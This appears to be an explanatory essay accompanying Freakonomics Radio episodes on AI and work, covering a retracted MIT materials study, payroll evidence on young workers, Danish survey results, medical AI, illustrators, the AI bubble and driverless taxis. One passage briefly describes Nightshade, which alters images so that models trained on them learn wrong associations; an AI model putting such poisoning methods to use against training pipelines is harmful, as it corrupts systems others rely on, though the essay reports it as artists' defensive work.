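The reading list for the San Francisco episode includes a paper with much bigger numbers. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, reported on 1,018 scientists at the research laboratory of a large American company. The company had supposedly given one team after another an AI tool for designing materials. By his account, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The best nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little. He also reported that 82% were less satisfied with their work, because the tool now generated the ideas.

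The paper impressed many people, including Autor and Acemoglu, who praised it in the press. It suggested that AI could speed up science and would help the strongest scientists most, the reverse of the call-center result.

On May 16, 2025, MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public circulation. Toner-Rodgers had left the university. Autor and Acemoglu also disowned the research. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, a computer scientist who knew materials science had brought them questions about it in January, the month of the live show. Dubner's team could not have known this when it compiled the list, but a listener who follows the reference today should disregard all of the paper's numbers.

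Two months before MIT's announcement, Krugman (2025) introduced a conversation with Brynjolfsson in *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?* by complaining that economists in general "don't know enough about the technology to make an informed judgment." The Toner-Rodgers affair partly supports his complaint. The statistics looked excellent to economists, and it took someone who knew how laboratories work to ask whether the experiment was plausible.

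AI may still help the strongest performers most in some jobs, as the evidence from Kenyan business owners suggests. A support agent can use an answer that a colleague has already found, but a scientist or a business owner with an unusual problem has to judge suggestions that nobody has tried. Without the materials paper, though, there is much less reason to be confident that AI helps the strongest most.

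### Young workers and payroll records

The evidence on employment and pay is newer than all of these interviews. Some of the most worrying comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson released with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen in August 2025. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and used monthly records covering millions of workers, which came from ADP, the largest American payroll company.

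Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 6%, while employment of older workers in the same occupations rose by 6 to 9%. Pay hardly changed. Employment of young software developers fell nearly 20% from its peak. Young people's employment also fell in customer service, where novices had gained the most from AI.

A company in trouble might cut its programmers and young staff for reasons unrelated to AI, so the economists compared workers within the same company in the same month. This removes the effect of a company shrinking overall. Employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs still fell by 13% relative to that of young workers in less exposed jobs. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, and the economists found no similar decline where people mostly used it as an aid.

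The timing is a reason to doubt that AI caused the decline, because employment began to fall soon after ChatGPT's release, when few companies had done much with it. Technology firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic, interest rates had risen sharply, and a change in tax law had made American software development more expensive. The within-firm comparison can't remove the effect of a shock that hits only a firm's young programmers. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern after excluding technology companies and computer jobs, which makes these other explanations less likely to account for all of the decline.

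The workers AI helps most are also the ones losing out. Both can be true because the call-center study measured the output of people who already had jobs, not whether employers would hire novices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the kind of knowledge found in books and manuals, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Older workers also know things that nobody has written down. If they can use AI to do the novice's work too, the firm can do without the novice.

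### Denmark, and why the results differ

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, first released in spring 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on Danish workers' pay or hours. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and customer-support agents, in 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Comparing people who used chatbots with people who didn't, they ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.

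Users said that AI saved them about 3% of their working time, far less than the 15% in the call center. An ordinary worker uses a chatbot now and then, for tasks that may not suit it, whereas the support agents had a tool built for their job that was on all day. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3 to 7% of the productivity gain reached workers' pay. A 3% time saving would then raise pay by 0.1 or 0.2%, too little for a survey of this size to detect. AI also created new tasks for about 8% of the workers, such as teachers who now had to check whether students had used it to cheat.

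The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The Danish survey followed people who had jobs, so it missed young people whom nobody hired. It also compared AI users with non-users in the same occupation. If AI lowered every translator's pay by 5% because customers expected cheaper translations, users and non-users would lose the same share and the comparison would show no effect. The American study compares occupations, so it would detect that loss, but anything else that happened to exposed occupations could also be mistaken for an effect of AI.

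The Danish surveys ended in 2024, before AI agents could do much programming unaided, so a null result from that year is weak evidence about 2026. It is also hard to measure who uses AI. Autor says in *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, that at least half of workers use it, and that more people use it than get it from their employers. A study that relies on what companies have bought would count many users as non-users.

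A serious problem for young people can also barely show up in national figures. If young workers in exposed jobs make up 3% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their employment lowers the total by 0.4%. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which rules out mass job loss so far, but payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month and hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

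Layoff counts don't help much in measuring AI's effect on jobs. Goldman Sachs found 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as *Fortune* reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in a typical month. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since it sounds better than weak sales. The change that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe would hardly show up in the count, because a firm can stop recruiting graduates without laying anyone off.

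A lasting fall in junior hiring would harm Autor's hopes for AI more than its effect on the unemployment rate suggests. He wants AI to help people who already have some training and experience, and support agents, programmers and legal assistants get much of theirs in their first job. Each employer can save money by leaving that training to others, but if most do, fewer people will eventually know enough to use the tools well.

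## Doctors, artists and drivers

New doctors in the United States must spend at least a year, and usually three or more, as hospital residents before they can practice alone, and the government pays hospitals for much of the cost. AI will therefore probably change doctors' daily work before it changes the number of doctors. In January 2026 Dubner discussed AI in medicine in "Can A.I. Save Your Life?", with Bob Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, and Pierre Elias, a cardiologist at Columbia University. Freakonomics Radio introduces the episode by saying that health care had tried and failed for 50 years to use AI.

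### Fifty years of medical AI

The early programs could fail even when their advice was good. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics. In a blinded test from 1979, experts judged 65% of its recommendations acceptable, against 42.5 to 62.5% for members of Stanford's medical faculty. Yet no hospital used it routinely. A doctor had to type in answers to a long list of questions, which could take half an hour, for help with a decision that normally took a few minutes. Decades later, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson and shelved it before using it with patients.

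Both projects started with diagnosis or treatment, where mistakes are most dangerous. In Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), Wachter says health care is learning not to "go too far too fast." His example is the digital scribe, software that listens to an appointment and drafts the doctor's note.

Wachter's caution comes partly from watching hospitals adopt electronic records. In Nuffield Trust's *In discussion with*, he says American health care went from almost no electronic records to nearly universal use in three to five years. In other industries, latecomers could copy companies that had spent ten years fixing the problems, but hospitals all had to learn at once. He was still hopeful. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *The productivity paradox*, he wrote that the paradox had eventually resolved in other industries, typically after about a decade.

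Wachter returned to the subject with Brynjolfsson in a 2023 article for the medical journal *JAMA*, *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Deliver on Its Promise in Health Care?* They accept that medicine is harder to change than most industries, but expect generative AI to bring benefits faster than electronic records did, because the technology improves quickly and hospitals that have already digitized their records are better prepared to reorganize staff and routines around it.

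The gains from scribes have been modest so far. In a randomized trial at UCLA with 238 doctors, one of two products cut the time spent on notes by about 10% compared with doctors who had neither, and the other made no clear difference. A doctor who writes notes for two hours a day would save about 12 minutes, less than most appointments take, so the doctor may go home less tired but will hardly see more patients. Wachter thinks scribes relieve a real annoyance without revolutionizing medicine.

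Many American clinics employ human scribes, often students who hope to enter medical school, to type notes during appointments. The software that helps doctors by taking these notes displaces the scribes, and the students among them also lose a chance to watch doctors at work.

Wachter told Tradeoffs that the adoption of AI in medicine would be "slow and bumpy" but inevitable, because he doubts the health system can meet its needs without it. This is mainly an argument for using AI where there are too few people to do the work. He also asks who will be legally liable when AI makes a clinical error. Until courts or lawmakers settle that, hospitals have a good reason to keep a doctor in charge of each decision, even where the software is usually right.

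The number of doctors who could lose work also depends on the size of the doctor shortage. Freakonomics Radio's *The Doctor Won’t See You Now* (2025), with the economist Karen Clay and the former public-health official Rochelle Walensky, traces the American shortage partly to a reform that closed bad medical schools a century ago. The number of schools fell from about 155 in 1910 to about 85 in 1920. The Association of American Medical Colleges projects a shortage of up to 86,000 doctors by 2036, and the country has roughly a million now. If the shortage were that large today, each doctor would have to treat about 9% more patients to close it, so AI could raise doctors' productivity by that much without putting any of them out of work.

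The shortage also lowers the standard that AI has to meet. One of the episode's questions is whether a bad doctor is worse than no doctor, and the same question applies to software. A chatbot that gives somewhat worse advice than a good doctor could harm a patient who would otherwise see one, but still help somebody facing a four-month wait.

### Hearts and mammograms

Elias works on screening for structural heart disease, which doctors mostly weren't doing before. The disease includes faulty valves and weakened heart muscle, and doctors diagnose it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that requires expensive equipment and trained staff. In NewYork-Presbyterian's *Can AI Detect Hidden Heart Disease?*, Elias compares heart disease with cancers that have routine screening tests and says "we have no equivalents for most forms of heart disease." His system, EchoNext, looks for signs of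 structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram, a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity that takes a few minutes.

EchoNext takes in the electrical signal from an electrocardiogram and estimates the probability that the patient has structural heart disease. It is not a large language model. NewYork-Presbyterian, the hospital system where Elias directs AI, says he and his colleagues trained it on more than 1.2 million pairs of electrocardiograms and echocardiograms from 230,000 patients. The echocardiogram in each pair showed whether the heart was damaged, so the system could learn which electrical patterns go with damage.

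For the 2025 study in *Nature*, 13 cardiologists checked electrocardiograms for structural heart disease in patients whose echocardiogram results the researchers knew. The cardiologists were right 64% of the time and EchoNext 77%. This is impressive, but cardiologists don't usually try to diagnose structural disease from electrocardiograms, because they can learn so little about it that way.

An AI tool that finds disease can easily create more work for doctors than it saves. In another part of the study, the researchers ran EchoNext on the records of nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram, without telling their doctors the results. It classed about 7,500 as high-risk. Over the next year 55% of those got an echocardiogram anyway, and nearly three-quarters of them had structural heart disease. If doctors had acted on the warnings, they would have ordered some 3,400 more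 scans and found perhaps 2,000 more sick people, all of whom would need a cardiologist.

Breast screening is closer to a real test of whether AI can replace radiologists, because reading mammograms is a large part of some radiologists' work. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Jessie Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomized trial with about 106,000 women. In the AI group, software estimated each woman's risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the software marking suspicious areas.

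Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%, according to *ecancer* (2026).

That doesn't mean Sweden could dismiss 44% of its breast radiologists, because they also examine women called back for further tests and take tissue samples. AI would save less work in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram and there is no second reading to remove. The number of radiologists needed also depends on demand for scans. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, since AI would soon do better. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016, *The New York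 Times* reported. They use AI every day, and doctors keep ordering more scans.

### Artists and the bubble

Illustrators have no licensing law to protect them, and nobody complains of a shortage of them. In early 2025 Dubner interviewed Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, for "How to Poison the A.I. Machine." Zhao argues that companies trained image generators on artists' work without paying for it, and that the generators now take those artists' customers. *Fighting back against AI piracy*, a University of Chicago podcast episode with Zhao and his colleague Heather Zheng, says that art by hundreds of thousands of people went into these programs.

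Some evidence supports the claim about lost customers. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu examined job postings on a large freelancing website. After image generators came out, postings for image work fell by 17% relative to postings for work that AI could not easily do. In a 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI, though people who had lost work were probably more likely to answer.

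Zhao's group offers artists two free programs. Glaze changes a picture in ways that people barely notice but that mislead a model about the artist's style. Nightshade alters pictures so that a model trained on enough of them learns wrong associations between words and images. The group says it wants to make unlicensed training expensive enough that companies would rather pay for a license.

Other researchers have since found ways to remove or get around such protection, and it can't help with pictures that companies have already copied. Even perfect protection would solve only part of Zhao's problem, because a café that wants a drawing of a cup for its menu doesn't care whose style it is in and could get one from a model trained entirely on licensed pictures. Licensing would give artists some income from training, but it would not bring back lost commissions.

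Payments from lawsuits have the same limitation. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books received final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (*The Rio Times*, 2026). It works out at roughly $3,000 a book, paid only once. Two California judges also found in 2025 that the AI companies' training in the cases before them was fair use, which requires no payment.

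Zhao also told Dubner that the AI bubble was bursting, which was a reasonable view in early 2025. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said in December 2024 that the usual way of improving models, training them on ever more text, would end because there was only one internet to learn from. OpenAI had also expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion.

Brynjolfsson, whom the show lists as a source for the episode, has long argued that a slow payoff is normal. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, he, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that companies adopting a new technology first spend heavily on training staff and redesigning work. Official statistics count this spending but miss most of what it produces, so measured productivity dips before it rises. He has also bet Gordon $400 that American productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year in the 2020s. His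 argument is a response to people who think AI is useless, but it doesn't show that the companies selling AI will ever earn back what they spend, which is what matters for a bubble.

The prediction that AI capabilities would plateau has failed. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's base models had been getting better at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Sutskever had expected this kind of training, called pretraining, to run out. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

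Revenue has also grown. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, *Fortune* reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It still had an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost triple its revenue a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

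The bubble did not burst in early 2025, but Zhao could still be right that there is one. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion in future years, or 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Those commitments make sense only if sales keep growing fast, and OpenAI's annualized revenue barely changed between September and November.

An AI crash may not matter much to an illustrator. Internet share prices collapsed after 2000, but people kept shopping online. Anyone can already download a free image generator, and it would still work if every AI company went bankrupt.

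### Drivers in Boston

A driverless taxi does the driver's whole job, at least while a passenger is in the car. Dubner devoted two episodes in March 2026 to PJ Vogt's series on the subject, and told Vogt he had been "anti-human driver" for about 50 years. Unlike ChatGPT, the AI in these taxis uses cameras and other sensors to recognize what is on the road, predicts how people and vehicles will move, and chooses a path. In Freakonomics Radio's *Are Human Drivers Finally Obsolete?* (2026), Vogt traces the technology to desert races that the Pentagon's research agency organized in 2004 and 2005. Sebastian Thrun's Stanford team won the second race by concentrating on software that learned to recognize the road, while others put more effort into the vehicle.

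Thrun lost a friend to a car accident as a teenager, and safety is the main argument for his invention. Driverless cars don't drink, text or get tired. By the time of the episodes, Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, was running them in ten American cities. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who appears in both episodes, has studied Waymo's crash data, and Freakonomics Radio's reading list includes his newsletter article on how few of the company's most serious crashes were its fault.

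Newer figures are consistent with this. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, according to *Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. The data are too limited for a reliable comparison of deaths, because at the US rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three over that distance. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure.

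Freakonomics Radio also cites survey figures showing that 76% of people who had used driverless cars had confidence in them, compared with 20% of people who hadn't. Riding in one may well reassure people, but nervous people are also less likely to ride in one.

The second episode, Freakonomics Radio's *In a Driverless World, Who Loses and Who Wins?*, is set in Boston, where Vogt interviewed city councilors Julia Mejia and Gabriela Coletta Zapata. Waymo has been testing cars there, and GBH's *What will it take for driverless taxis to come to Boston* (2026) describes the resistance from some politicians and unions as "an over-my-dead-body situation." The unions' argument is mostly about who gets the money. A union organizer told Vogt that the companies "stand to make an unfathomable amount of money" by eliminating working-class jobs. About 4.8 million Americans drive for a living.

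Boston's drivers had an extra reason to feel cheated. In November 2024, Massachusetts voters gave Uber and Lyft drivers the right to unionize. Striking worked for the screenwriters, but drivers can't use a strike to stop a company that runs driverless cars.

Carl Richardson, president of Guide Dog Users of Massachusetts and coordinator of disability access at the State House, gives the episode a different view of what drivers do. Many blind people report that ride-hailing drivers cancel or pull away when they see a guide dog, which is illegal. A driverless car has no driver to refuse the dog, but it may be less useful to a wheelchair user who needs a ramp and a person to fasten the straps.

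One proposal before Boston's city council would require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle. This would keep a job in each car but remove the wage savings that make the business attractive, so it would probably amount to a ban. Blind riders would wait longer for an alternative to drivers who refuse them, and if Waymo's safety figures also apply in Boston's snow, more people would get hurt.

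Far fewer than 4.8 million jobs are under immediate threat. Waymo gave more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. If a full-time driver manages two rides an hour for 40 hours a week, those rides equal the work of about 6,250 drivers nationwide. Truck drivers have some protection because they also inspect, load and refuel their trucks, but long stretches of highway are the easiest part of the job to automate. Aurora, led by Thrun's former colleague Chris Urmson, already runs driverless trucks in Texas.

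Driverless taxis create some new work. Waymo employs "fleet response agents," who help remotely when a car encounters a situation it can't handle. But the company saves money only if one agent can look after many cars, and agents don't have to live in the city where the cars drive. Waymo told a Senate committee in February 2026 that some of its agents are in the Philippines.

Vogt says the people who once fought the automobile were right that it would initially destroy many jobs and that it was dangerous. He says it took decades of licenses, traffic lights and seatbelts to make it tolerable. But cars created more jobs than they destroyed. The Teamsters, one of the unions now fighting driverless vehicles, took their name from people who drove teams of horses. Their members could move to trucks because a truck still needed a driver.
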